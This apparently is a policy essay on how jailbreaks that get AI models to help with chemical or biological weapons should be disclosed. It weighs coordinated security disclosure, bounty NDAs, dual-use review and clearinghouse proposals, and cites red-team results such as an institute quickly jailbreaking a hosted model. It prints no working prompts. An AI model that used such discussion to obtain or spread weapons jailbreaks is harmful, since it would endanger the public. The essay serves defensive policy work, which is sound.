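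Every Wassenaar member except the United States had already put the 2013 controls into national law, according to The Hill. The US paused its version and went back to negotiate. Hinck (2018) reports in *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools* that the US won exceptions for research in December 2017. Moussouris told CyberScoop that researchers who disclose flaws or respond to attacks would no longer have to worry about needing a licence to share their tools abroad.

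Correcting the wording took four years. A dual-use rule for jailbreaks could repeat the mistake if it restricted all sharing of a working prompt, because anyone who found one would then need permission to warn the developer. The rule would have to exempt reports to developers and government testers from the start.

### Testers who won't sign

Moussouris has also criticised contracts that require silence. Since payment isn't guaranteed, she doubts that finders should agree to one "for the privilege of telling an organization what's wrong with them". Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who quote her, also found a forum user interested in OpenAI's biological bounty who nevertheless thought "signing an NDA in this area is a lot to ask".

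Software researchers made the same complaint years earlier. Jonathan Leitschuh, who found a serious flaw in the video service Zoom, said that bounty platforms didn't hold companies to a 90-day deadline and seemed to be trying to buy silence (quoted in Schneier, 2020, *Bug Bounty Programs Are Being Used to Buy Silence*). The lawyer Kendra Albert argued in a 2025 talk that contracts requiring silence undo the original bargain of coordinated disclosure. A permanent NDA keeps the finder silent whether or not the company fixes the flaw. Schneier (2025), in *Legal Restrictions on Vulnerability Disclosure*, reprints the talk's summary with his own 2007 warning that private reporting works "only as long as full disclosure is the threat".

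These complaints don't show how many skilled testers stay away. Finding out would require developers to publish how many people they invited, how many refused to sign an NDA, and why. Some testers will agree to stay silent for a large enough reward. NDAs can also make research possible. Bratus said that his team could not have studied the security of electrical grid equipment without one, because the vendor would not have given them access.

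There is better evidence that legal risk in general deters researchers. Park and Thomas (2026), in *Sticking their heads out above the parapets*, interviewed 36 researchers in the US and Britain about 130 projects and incidents, as well as 8 professionals who help researchers in legal trouble. Some researchers had abandoned projects or withheld findings. Others were too afraid to report flaws, and three had been offered "life-changing money" for what they had collected, according to *Above the Parapets* (2026). The sale of a private collection of working weapons jailbreaks would be much more dangerous.

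Security researchers interviewed for *The Legal Risks That Chill Good-Faith Security Research* (Pisaniello, Park and Thomas, 2026) mentioned contracts more often than any other legal risk, including anti-hacking laws. But Park and Thomas had looked for people who had faced legal risk, so their interviews can't be used to estimate how common the problem is. In *Under Pressure* (2026), a survey of security researchers and journalists, most people who had received threats did not retract or change their work, but neither study could count people who never started such work.

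### Who gets left out

A reviewer has to decide whom to trust, and credentials are the easiest thing to check. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticises OpenAI's and Anthropic's biological bounties for seeking applicants with relevant experience. The NDA makes it even harder for newcomers, because those who get into one programme can't publish the work that would show others what they can do. The post suggests letting newcomers prove their skill in a test environment that contains nothing sensitive.

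Life-science review also relies on a committee at the researcher's institution. Someone working independently has no such committee, and a small university may have nobody who understands both chatbots and nerve agents. Jaime Yassif of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit, told the National Academies workshop that independent academics and small startups lack the money to build systems for controlled access. She thought governments would have to help pay for them.

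Researchers at an institution can still lack support. Pisaniello and colleagues found that researchers' experiences with university lawyers were more negative than positive, and one researcher warned that those lawyers are there to protect the university. People who had worked in both universities and industry generally felt safer in industry. Strict rules might therefore push jailbreak research towards the companies whose models it is supposed to test.

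### Untested claims of robustness

If testers stay away or don't publish their findings, the public has to rely on the developer's account of how well its safeguards work. AISI quickly jailbroke Claude Fable 5, although a public bounty had found no universal jailbreak. If AISI had signed a permanent NDA, the public might have heard only the bounty's result.

Outsiders also depend on the developer for access, which it can withdraw from a critic. Even established testers have limited influence. Gleave's organisation, FAR.AI, tests models for several developers before release, yet Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that companies dispute its severity ratings and decide alone when to update their safeguards. An independent reviewer with the power to publish its own verdict could correct this. But if the developer ran the review or could veto its conclusions, dual-use rules would give the developer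 a respectable reason to hide a failure.

### When the most cautious reviewer decides

Review can also lead authors to remove more detail than necessary. Diggans said the reviewers of the DNA study disagreed widely about what was dangerous. The most cautious reviewers can have the most influence, because authors keep removing details until everyone is satisfied.

A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose five reviewers read a paper, and each has a 20% chance of wrongly objecting to a harmless detail. If one objection is enough to remove it, the detail survives only if all five accept it:

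0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33

If a single objection were enough to remove a detail, the paper would lose about two-thirds of its harmless details. This is the unilateralist's curse in reverse, because the most pessimistic reviewer decides for everyone. If it took three objections, the paper would lose only about 6%. Real reviewers influence each other, so the exact figures would differ. A majority vote would let through some details that only one expert recognised as dangerous. That expert should therefore have a chance to explain the danger before the others vote.

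Clear instructions can also help reviewers agree. EvolutionaryScale, a company that makes AI models of proteins, asked its reviewers to focus on concrete, immediate risks. Nick Sofroniew of the company told the workshop that the reviewers agreed fairly easily.

### What could an outsider still check?

People who favour restrictions reply that most of these drawbacks are avoidable. A paper can leave out only the working prompt and the hazardous answers, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose, and still describe the weakness, the success rate and the developer's response. The finder keeps the credit and other researchers learn that the problem exists, though they would have more trouble checking the finding.

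| Claim in the paper | With the general account alone | With vetted access to the prompt and answers |
|---|---|---|
| The jailbreak worked | Readers must trust the finder or the developer | A government tester could repeat it before the fix |
| The explanation is right | A rival laboratory could test it on harmless tasks | The laboratory could also test it on weapons questions |
| Other models have the same weakness | A skilled team could search for it but might miss it | Other developers could test for it directly |
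| The answers would really help someone make a weapon | Readers can't tell | An expert in that kind of weapon could judge |
| The fix works | Readers must trust the developer | A tester could try the prompt and variants of it |

Vetted access therefore recovers most of what redaction loses. But once the developer changes a hosted model, nobody outside the company can repeat the original attack, even if the prompt is public. An outside tester would have to confirm the result before the fix, or the developer would have to keep the old version available for testing.

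The general account may also be hard to separate from the dangerous details. Bratus compared understanding an attack to knowing the quadratic formula, because anyone who knows the formula can solve the equations. A description that helps a rival laboratory test the explanation may be enough for a skilled attacker to rebuild the prompt. A vaguer description is safer but less informative for other researchers. They lose little from redaction when a short description is enough to warn people, but much more when the mechanism itself is the discovery.

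Harmless stand-in tasks can recover some of the lost science. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains that researchers often measure AI's help with similar but safe tasks, such as making a medicine or growing low-risk bacteria, because a study of real weapons development could accidentally break national security laws or the treaties on biological and chemical weapons. Active Site likewise had novices work with a harmless virus.

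Safeguards need a different kind of stand-in, such as a classifier that blocks questions about making cheese. A developer could train it with the same methods as its weapons classifier, then let anyone attack it and publish everything. Other laboratories could repeat the attacks and compare defences without producing anything dangerous. But a successful attack on the cheese classifier wouldn't prove that the weapons classifier fails, because the two have different training examples and different thresholds for blocking. Someone would still have to run a few tests on the weapons classifier.

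Stand-ins also don't reliably show how dangerous an answer is. A model that explains how to make a medicine may give useless instructions for a nerve agent, or the reverse. Diggans noted that his team couldn't make its altered proteins in a laboratory to test whether they would work as weapons, so reviewers had to rely on opinion.

### A doctoral student's first year

Suppose that on January 1 a computer science doctoral student finds a universal jailbreak that gets a hosted model to help with chemical weapons. She has the working prompt, the model's answers and a good idea of why the attack works. The developer fixes the model on March 1. These dates are invented, as are the acceptance and review times that follow.

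Under coordinated disclosure, she reports the jailbreak on January 1 and waits to publish. If she follows Project Zero's rules, she can publish everything on March 31, 30 days after the March 1 fix. CERT/CC's usual 45 days would end on February 15, two weeks before the fix, so she would need an extension. She then sends a paper to a security conference. Some conferences now ask authors to consider who might be harmed. For example, USENIX Security 2026 requires an ethics analysis of everyone the research affects, according to *A Guide to Stakeholder Analysis for Cybersecurity Researchers* (2025). If the conference rejects her paper, she can still post it elsewhere.

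Suppose she applies to a developer's bounty programme that requires a permanent NDA, and it accepts her on February 1. She might earn a large reward. Anthropic's programme, for example, now pays up to $35,000, according to the Effective Altruism Forum post. The developer fixes the model a month later but doesn't have to tell her. At the end of the year, she still can't publish even a general account without the developer's consent. She may need a new thesis chapter, and she can't show the old one to an employer.

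No US rule clearly requires life-science review of the researcher's work, so suppose her university has adopted it voluntarily. If she had planned the test, a committee would have approved it before January. If she found the jailbreak by accident, she stops and tells the committee, which lets her warn the developer the same day. On April 1, after a 90-day review, the committee approves a paper that describes the jailbreak in general terms and gives its success rate. The committee withholds the prompt and the model's answers, but other developers and government testers can apply to see them.

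| | Coordinated disclosure | Permanent NDA | Life-science review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who hears in January? | The developer | Nobody, until the bounty accepts her | The committee and the developer |
| What can she publish by mid-April? | Everything, including the prompt | Nothing without consent | The general account and success rate |
| What can she publish by December 31? | Everything | Nothing without consent | The same, unless the committee releases more |
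| Who decides? | She does | The developer | The committee, then the journal or conference |
| Who can check her result? | Anyone, though not on the fixed model | Whoever the developer allows | Vetted testers |

In this example, she would publish about as late under review as under coordinated disclosure, and she would mainly lose the right to release the prompt. This assumes the committee answers on time. If it took nine months, or if one member objected to her explanation of the weakness, she could end the year with little more than she would have under the NDA.

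A rival may publish the same attack while she waits. She can protect her claim that she found it first by posting a cryptographic hash of her report, a short code computed from the file that doesn't reveal its contents. When she later releases the report to a journal or a vetted reader, anyone who has it can recompute the hash and confirm that she had the same file when she posted the hash in January. She should post it before signing anything. She should also ask her own lawyer, not the university's, whether the NDA would cover work she did before joining the bounty program.

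## Should dual-use rules replace security disclosure or be joined to it?

A doctoral student whose work gets a quick and fair life-science review may lose little except the right to publish the working prompt. Dual-use rules could therefore replace coordinated disclosure for weapons jailbreaks, or change only the parts that suit them poorly.

Nobody appears to have published an argument for fully replacing security disclosure with dual-use rules. Grinbaum and Adomaitis (2023) come closest in *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models*. They propose treating research on powerful language models as dual-use research of concern (DURC) and rewrite the seven US categories of concern to fit it. But they discuss language model research in general, not jailbreaks, and they want developers to publish adversarial test results alongside each model, which is more openness than current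 bounty NDAs allow. Happe and colleagues make the much weaker claim that the dual-use approach is increasingly relevant to research on attack tools.

Someone who wants dual-use rules to replace security disclosure could argue that the public bears the harm of a weapons jailbreak but can't repair the model, and that the harm may be irreversible. They could add that releasing working details creates more risk than it removes, that dual-use review controls this risk better than an embargo does, and that the burden on research is bearable. Different people defend parts of this argument, and each part faces a serious objection.

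### The public bears the harm and cannot repair the model

One could take this as a reason to tell people more. People who can't patch a model can still press legislators to act, and others can act on their behalf. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) lists possible defenders, including government agencies, companies that rent out computing power, and DNA synthesis companies. A DNA synthesis company that learns a chatbot now gives good advice about a particular toxin can check orders related to that toxin more closely.

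But none of these defenders needs the working prompt. The DNA maker needs to know which toxin is involved, and the legislator needs to know how long the developer took to respond. The public can't protect itself, which justifies keeping the prompt out of general circulation but not withholding everything else.

### The harm may be irreversible

The AI benchmarking consortium MLCommons accepts this premise. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) treated every decision to publish as irreversible and judged it by the worst realistic harm rather than the typical harm. According to Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot*, more than 100 researchers have endorsed limits on certain infectious disease data for a similar reason. They would restrict only a narrow set of data and leave most biological data open.

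However, an attack that succeeds because a jailbreak wasn't fixed is also irreversible. In the break-even model, more severe harm multiplies the dangers of silence and publication by the same factor, so severity alone is not a reason to prefer either one.

A finder who withholds a jailbreak prompt can still publish it later, but publication can't be undone. Waiting is valuable when the finder expects to learn something soon, such as whether the developer will respond or whether an expert thinks the model's answers are correct. Waiting loses that value once there is nothing more to learn, so irreversibility is a better argument for a pause with review dates than for permanent secrecy.

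### Releasing working details adds more risk than it removes

One objection is that many working jailbreaks are already public, so someone who can use them may not need a new one. Maple and colleagues tried known jailbreak techniques on eight open-weight models, using 24 test requests for each of 11 kinds of harm. The share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% without the techniques to 18.65% with them. Indiscriminate weapons was one of the two categories with the largest increases.

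These figures are approximate, because the automated graders tended to mark safe answers as unsafe. They also come from open models, not the best-defended hosted ones, for which working jailbreaks are harder to find. They are also partly evidence against publication, since techniques that had long been public still worked.

Maple and colleagues add that developers can train a model against published prompts, which raises its test scores without making it more robust. A finder who wants a thorough fix therefore has a reason to hold back some variants for testing. The premise is probably right when a developer acts on private reports, and much less certain when the developer ignores them.

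### Dual-use review controls the risk better than an embargo

A security disclosure embargo ends on a fixed date, even if the finding is still dangerous. A dual-use review can start before the research does and can make release depend on a change in the danger. But it has no authority over most of the people who find jailbreaks.

The US rules depend mainly on federal research funding. Grinbaum and Adomaitis concede that this gives governments little influence over language models, because private companies develop most of them. They add that any such framework would lack "teeth", because the field is international and easy to enter. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity* lists an option for Congress to extend oversight to privately funded research. Even a broad law would rarely reach someone who posts a prompt from a throwaway account in another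 country. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, many jailbreakers already choose to publish on X.

A strict rule would also change who publishes. Universities and security firms would obey it, but careless and anonymous finders would keep publishing. Some people who now report jailbreaks might stop. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite Anthropic's warning that a malicious finder without a legitimate, well-paid channel may sell a jailbreak on the black market. They also note that a vendor's legal threats or broken promises can lead to public release, and give the example of an independent researcher who recently published six Microsoft flaws.

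Defenders of review can answer that coordinated disclosure doesn't bind anonymous posters either. Finders mostly follow it by choice, because it offers them credit, sometimes money, and a date when they can go public. A review that offered the same things could attract many of the same people. *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* describes a proposal of this kind by Snyder and colleagues for the life sciences, in which an independent authority would give researchers technical help and let them report incidents without punishment, with graduated penalties available if needed.

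Institutions may also come to find a larger share of the most dangerous jailbreaks. Few hobbyists could afford the computing that OpenAI used to search for weaknesses in GPT-6 Astra, and if beating the best safeguards comes to require such resources, rules for institutions will cover more of the danger. This is speculative, and AISI needed only hours to jailbreak several models this year. For now, those who run a disclosure scheme have to persuade finders to use it, because mandatory rules would miss too many of them.

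### The cost to research is bearable

This premise holds if reviewers respond quickly and withhold only the prompt and the hazardous answers. But Grinbaum and Adomaitis worry that less established teams may struggle to comply with the rules.

Zhang and colleagues faced a mild version of the problem when they found that AI greatly helped novices with difficult biology questions. They acknowledged that the result might draw attention to a new danger, but published it without operational detail because they thought hiding it would obscure a fast-changing risk and hold back safeguards. Readers lost little from the omission, since the main finding was the size of the effect.

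Secrecy harms the public as well as researchers, because the public relies on the developer to keep its model safe and can't inspect it. A rule that hides a jailbreak from attackers may also hide it from voters, customers and courts, who then can't tell a developer that took five months to fix a dangerous flaw from one that took five days. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think current NDAs protect developers' reputations more than they protect the public.

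Developers also have money at stake. In April 2026 OpenAI testified for a bill that would have limited AI companies' liability for mass harm, but it later backed away after a public backlash. A government that controls the secret may have its own failures to hide, such as an agency's failure to act on a report.

The facts needed to judge a developer are mostly different from the facts that help an attacker. Nobody can reproduce the jailbreak from the date of the report, an independent grade of the jailbreak's severity and the number of days until a fix. But naming a model with an unfixed weapons jailbreak shows attackers where to look, so the notice may have to leave out the kind of weapon or wait a few weeks.

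Someone other than the developer has to control that notice, and life-science review doesn't assign anyone to do it. A university committee can approve a finder's paper, but it can't make an AI company fix its model and has no duty to report how quickly the company acted. Replacing security disclosure would therefore remove most of the pressure on the developer. The case for replacement justifies withholding prompts and answers for as long as they are dangerous, but not giving up the private report, the deadline for some public account, or the finder's credit.

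### When many finders each decide alone

The unilateralist's curse, by which the most optimistic finder decides for everyone, is one of the best reasons to add shared review. It gets worse as more people find the same jailbreak. If 20 finders each have a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe to publish, the chance that at least one of them releases it is:

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88

A panel can do much better than a lone finder. If five reviewers each have the same 10% chance of error and decide by majority, the panel wrongly approves publication only when at least three of them are wrong:

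10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.009

That is less than 1%. Real reviewers would do worse, because they read the same report and tend to make the same mistakes.

The larger problem is finders who never consult the panel. Suppose the panel is always right, but some of the 20 finders still decide alone.

| Finders who decide alone | Chance that at least one wrongly publishes |
|---|---|
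| 20 | 88% |
| 10 | 65% |
| 5 | 41% |
| 1 | 10% |
| 0 | 0% |

Persuading half the finders to join reduces the risk only from 88% to 65%. Those who stay outside may be more careless than average, which would raise the remaining risk above 65%. Past a certain point, recruiting finders matters more than improving the panel's judgement. Few finders would join a panel they see as slow or as a tool of the developers.

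A quick fix also weakens the curse because it leaves less time for others to find the jailbreak. If two people a month discover a jailbreak that still works, there will be 20 finders if the developer takes ten months to fix it, but only one if it takes two weeks. In this example, the faster fix alone cuts the risk from 88% to 10%. Security disclosure reduces the number of people who face the decision, and shared review improves each decision, so the two work well together.

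Someone who finds a jailbreak and has no panel to consult can still allow for the unilateralist's curse. If others have probably found the same jailbreak and kept quiet, their silence is some evidence that publishing is a bad idea. It isn't proof, because they may be bound by an NDA.

### Proposals for combining the two

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want two changes, one that developers could make now and one that would take longer. Developers would first limit their NDAs to full prompts and harmful outputs. Finders could then tell governments, warn other developers whose models have the same weakness, and later publish a general account. Each developer would also publish its grading criteria in enough detail for an outside specialist to apply them. Ideally, a finder who disagreed with a grade could appeal to an independent expert. The developer's leadership would have to approve any decision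 to overrule the expert, and published statistics would show how often that happened.

Later, an independent clearinghouse would take over much of this work. It would check finders' identities, accept reports all year, and enlist outside specialists to judge whether dangerous answers were correct. It would then tell every affected developer and the relevant governments at the same time, under a limited embargo. During the embargo, it could host shared data developers need to train their classifiers. Afterwards, it would help the finder publish with credit, pay a bounty from the developers' contributions, and report how often each model failed, how badly, and how long the fixes took.

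This design deals with most of the problems of replacement but creates others. The clearinghouse would hold working jailbreak prompts for many companies' models, making it a very attractive target for thieves. Developers would fund the bounties and could threaten to stop funding them. The identity check would also exclude anonymous finders, who are already the hardest to persuade. A separate inbox that accepts anonymous reports but pays no reward would reduce this last problem.

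CNAS proposes that the US government do this work through CAISI and the NSA, which would meet model developers every month to discuss whether attackers or defenders were ahead. They would also run a standing process to take in each new jailbreak, reproduce it and its variants, and test it on other companies' models. After grading the jailbreak, they would share the results across the government and authorise public disclosure in the way that least endangers security.

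A government can bring in weapons experts with security clearances, which a small charity can't easily do. But the word "authorise" may overstate the government's power. US courts rarely let officials block publication in advance, so the process would mostly bind finders who had agreed to it. The NSA also spies on foreign computer systems, so it could have its own reasons for keeping a useful cyber jailbreak secret. An independent body with the right to publish response times would be a useful check.

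O'Brien and colleagues developed their scheme from research and interviews with 66 experts. It covers reports of what a model can do, whether or not anyone has defeated its safeguards. Finders, including developers and outside researchers, would report a dangerous capability to a coordinator, preferably inside the US government. The coordinator would sort the reports and pass the serious ones to the agencies best able to respond.

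In a hypothetical cyber example, a developer finds during training that its model can break into critical infrastructure by itself. It tells the coordinator, which alerts the US cybersecurity agency. The agency confirms the result while the developer tightens security around the model. Officials and the developer then use the model to find and patch weaknesses. A year later, a rival country has an equally capable model, but its attacks achieve very little because of the patches.

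O'Brien and colleagues reason that defenders have more time while attackers neither know about a capability nor have access to it. A jailbreak can give attackers access, so the coordinator would need reports of failed safeguards as well as new capabilities. Their scheme also built on reporting duties in a 2023 executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025, so Congress or the White House would have to create a new legal basis for mandatory reports.

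Rebecca Hersman, a former head of the Pentagon agency that counters weapons of mass destruction, proposes a classified centre in *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (2026). Government and AI companies would use it to share intelligence, test models and assess information hazards. Hersman warns that export control law can make it safer for a company to stay silent than to share a dangerous finding, and suggests legal protection for those who report. She would also bar officials from using shared threat data to punish companies. The centre could judge a nerve agent recipe better than most civilian bodies, but most independent finders would never get the clearance to take part.

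MLCommons offers a model for what to publish. It gives each tested system an overall grade and reports how much its safety worsens under attack. For each kind of harm and each class of attack, it publishes only results pooled across all the systems. It withholds the prompts, code and exact attacks from the public, and reserves the full evidence for authorised auditors and trusted researchers. For weapons, Maple and colleagues expect never to publish anything more detailed than the pooled results.

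*BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026), a test of how AI agents handle biosecurity risks, uses a similar division. Its public version contains two example tasks, and access to the full set of 107 is restricted.

Pooling results across systems protects the public by hiding from attackers which model is easiest to jailbreak for weapons help, but it also protects that model's developer from criticism. Maple and colleagues also withhold results for individual systems because they can't yet give reliable margins of error. They plan to publish more detail for other kinds of harm when they can. For weapons, an auditor could privately tell each developer and its government how the developer's model performed, though customers would still not know.

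| Proposal | Who receives the details | Main weakness for jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Barton-Cooper and Gleave's clearinghouse | Affected developers and governments, all at once | It depends on developers' money and cooperation |
| CNAS's standing process | CAISI, the NSA and other US agencies | The government decides what the public learns |
| O'Brien and colleagues' coordinator | Agencies, developers and others able to respond | It deals with capabilities more than failed safeguards |
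| Hersman's classified centre | Staff with clearances in government and companies | Most independent and foreign finders can't take part |
| MLCommons' graded release | Authorised auditors and trusted researchers | The public can't see which model is weakest on weapons |

### Two precedents from DNA screening

The closest precedent for a mixed system is the 2025 *Science* study of how AI-altered proteins got past DNA-order screening. According to Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project*, Eric Horvitz, the company's chief scientist, began the work in late 2023. He and his colleague Bruce Wittmann used a computer to generate thousands of variants of the toxin ricin and tested them with two DNA makers.

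The team then had to decide whom to tell. Jacob Beal, who works on screening software at the defence contractor RTX BBN, suggested including anyone who could already repeat the experiment within a few hours. For such people, he said, "there's no point in trying to erect a door behind them". Someone who finds a jailbreak could use the same test. Government testers who could probably find the jailbreak themselves are safer to consult than a weapons expert who has never tried to break a chatbot, although the finder may need that expert to judge the chatbot's answers.

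The team also asked Microsoft's security staff how they handle unpatched flaws and adopted a process modelled on computer emergency response teams. It worked confidentially with DNA makers, biosecurity groups and policymakers for ten months. After the repairs, the tools detected an average of 97% of the variants most likely to keep their function, according to *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*. The team therefore published when the repair was substantial but still imperfect. Jailbreak finders will need a similar standard, because no developer can promise that a classifier will catch every variant of a jailbreak.

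Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* explains how readers can apply for the paper's sensitive data and code. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit, checks each applicant's identity, affiliation and purpose, and then an expert committee decides. The material is tiered by how dangerous it is, and successful applicants sign an agreement suited to what they receive. IBBIS can release material if it becomes less dangerous, and another trusted organisation will take over if IBBIS closes. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to keep the system running.

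This combines both traditions. The private warning and the repair before publication came from computer security, and the vetted access with no automatic release date came from the life sciences. The decision about who would hold the withheld details also came before publication. The 2011 plan for the bird flu papers had failed partly over that question.

The Microsoft project was an unusually favourable case. The companies with the faulty tools cooperated, and Microsoft had the money and contacts to bring them together. A lone finder whose report goes unanswered has none of these advantages and would need a permanent organisation to provide them. The project also took about two years from start to publication, and an AI developer may have replaced its model several times by then.

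In DNA screening, the Sequence Biosecurity Risk Consortium (SBRC) now maintains a shared definition of which genetic sequences should cause concern. Alexanian, Beal and Lababidi explain in *Coordinating Vulnerability Disclosure for Biosecurity Sequence Screening Tools* that one weakness often affects several tools, because they rely on the same public data and the same understanding of biology. Telling only one vendor would leave the others exposed. Jailbreaks that work on several companies' models create the same problem.

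SBRC members have taken part in several coordinated responses to possible weaknesses, including the Paraphrase Project and a study of split toxins led by Ben-Gurion University in Israel. The consortium has written data-sharing agreements based on security practice and is setting up a permanent working group. In a 2026 appeal for funds, it reported more than 30 member organisations, including all the major providers of screening tools and the Frontier Model Forum. But it relies on volunteers with limited time, and it had enough money only until the end of the year. A clearinghouse for jailbreaks would need steadier funding, because it couldn't safely close while holding working prompts.

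### Four findings under three sets of rules

The choice of rules matters little for some jailbreaks and a great deal for others. Of the four hypothetical jailbreaks in the table, the narrow one helps with a cyber task that weaker models can also do, and the other three give real help with biological or chemical weapons. The security column uses Project Zero's disclosure deadlines, and the dual-use column assumes that someone has extended life-science review to AI.

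| Finding | Security rules | Dual-use rules | Mixed rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow cyber bypass | Developer told first; everything public 30 days after a timely fix, or at 90 days | Review first, then probably everything public | Developer told first; everything public once fixed, or at 90 days |
| Universal jailbreak of one hosted model | The same dates, with the prompt included | General account public after review; prompt for vetted readers only | Developer and outside tester told at once; general account public after the fix; prompt for vetted testers only |
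| Universal jailbreak that works across developers | Every developer told; everything public at the deadline, even if one has no fix | The same as for one model, but nobody has the job of telling the other developers | Every developer told on the same day; general account public after the last major fix; prompt for vetted testers only |
| Universal jailbreak of an open-weight model | Maker told; everything public at the deadline, though old copies stay vulnerable | General account public after review; prompt withheld with no end date | Maker, hosting companies and government told; general account public after about 30 days; prompt for vetted testers only |

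Security disclosure rules already work well for the narrow cyber bypass. The finder should first check that weaker models can do the same task, and ask someone else to confirm it. If the model's answer revealed an unpatched software flaw, the finder also has to report it to the vendor and wait for a separate fix. A narrow bypass that gives much more help than other models do should be handled like a universal one.

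For a universal jailbreak of one hosted model, the finder would give the prompt and redacted answers to the developer and an outside tester on the first day. If the developer fixed the model and the tester confirmed it, the finder could publish a general account with the success rate and the time the fix took. If there were no fix after 90 days, the tester would publish the developer's name, the date of the report and a severity grade to put pressure on the developer, but would withhold the method so that others couldn't use it. Vetted testers could use the prompt to check later models, and a reviewer would reconsider every six months whether the prompt was still dangerous. The unredacted answers would go only to the experts who need to assess them, and would stay private after the fix.

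When a jailbreak works on several developers' models, a clearinghouse should test the models and notify the developers, since a finder would have to break several companies' rules to run the tests. One slow developer could delay publication of the general description of the weakness for everyone. After 90 days, the clearinghouse could name the developers that still have no fix, but it should withhold the description until they do. Publishing both together would tell a skilled attacker what to try and where.

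An open-weight model needs a different timetable, because waiting for a fix doesn't protect the copies people have already downloaded. The maker can improve its next version, and companies that host the model for customers can add classifiers within weeks. Governments and DNA synthesis companies can also prepare for the kind of help the model gives. After that, delay achieves little, so the finder can publish the general account. Keeping the prompt private still hinders a novice who uses a hosted copy without good filters, but not someone able to train the refusals away. Before publishing anything, the finder should have a tester try the same prompt on the main hosted models. If it works there too, the finder should follow the timetable for jailbreaks that work across developers.
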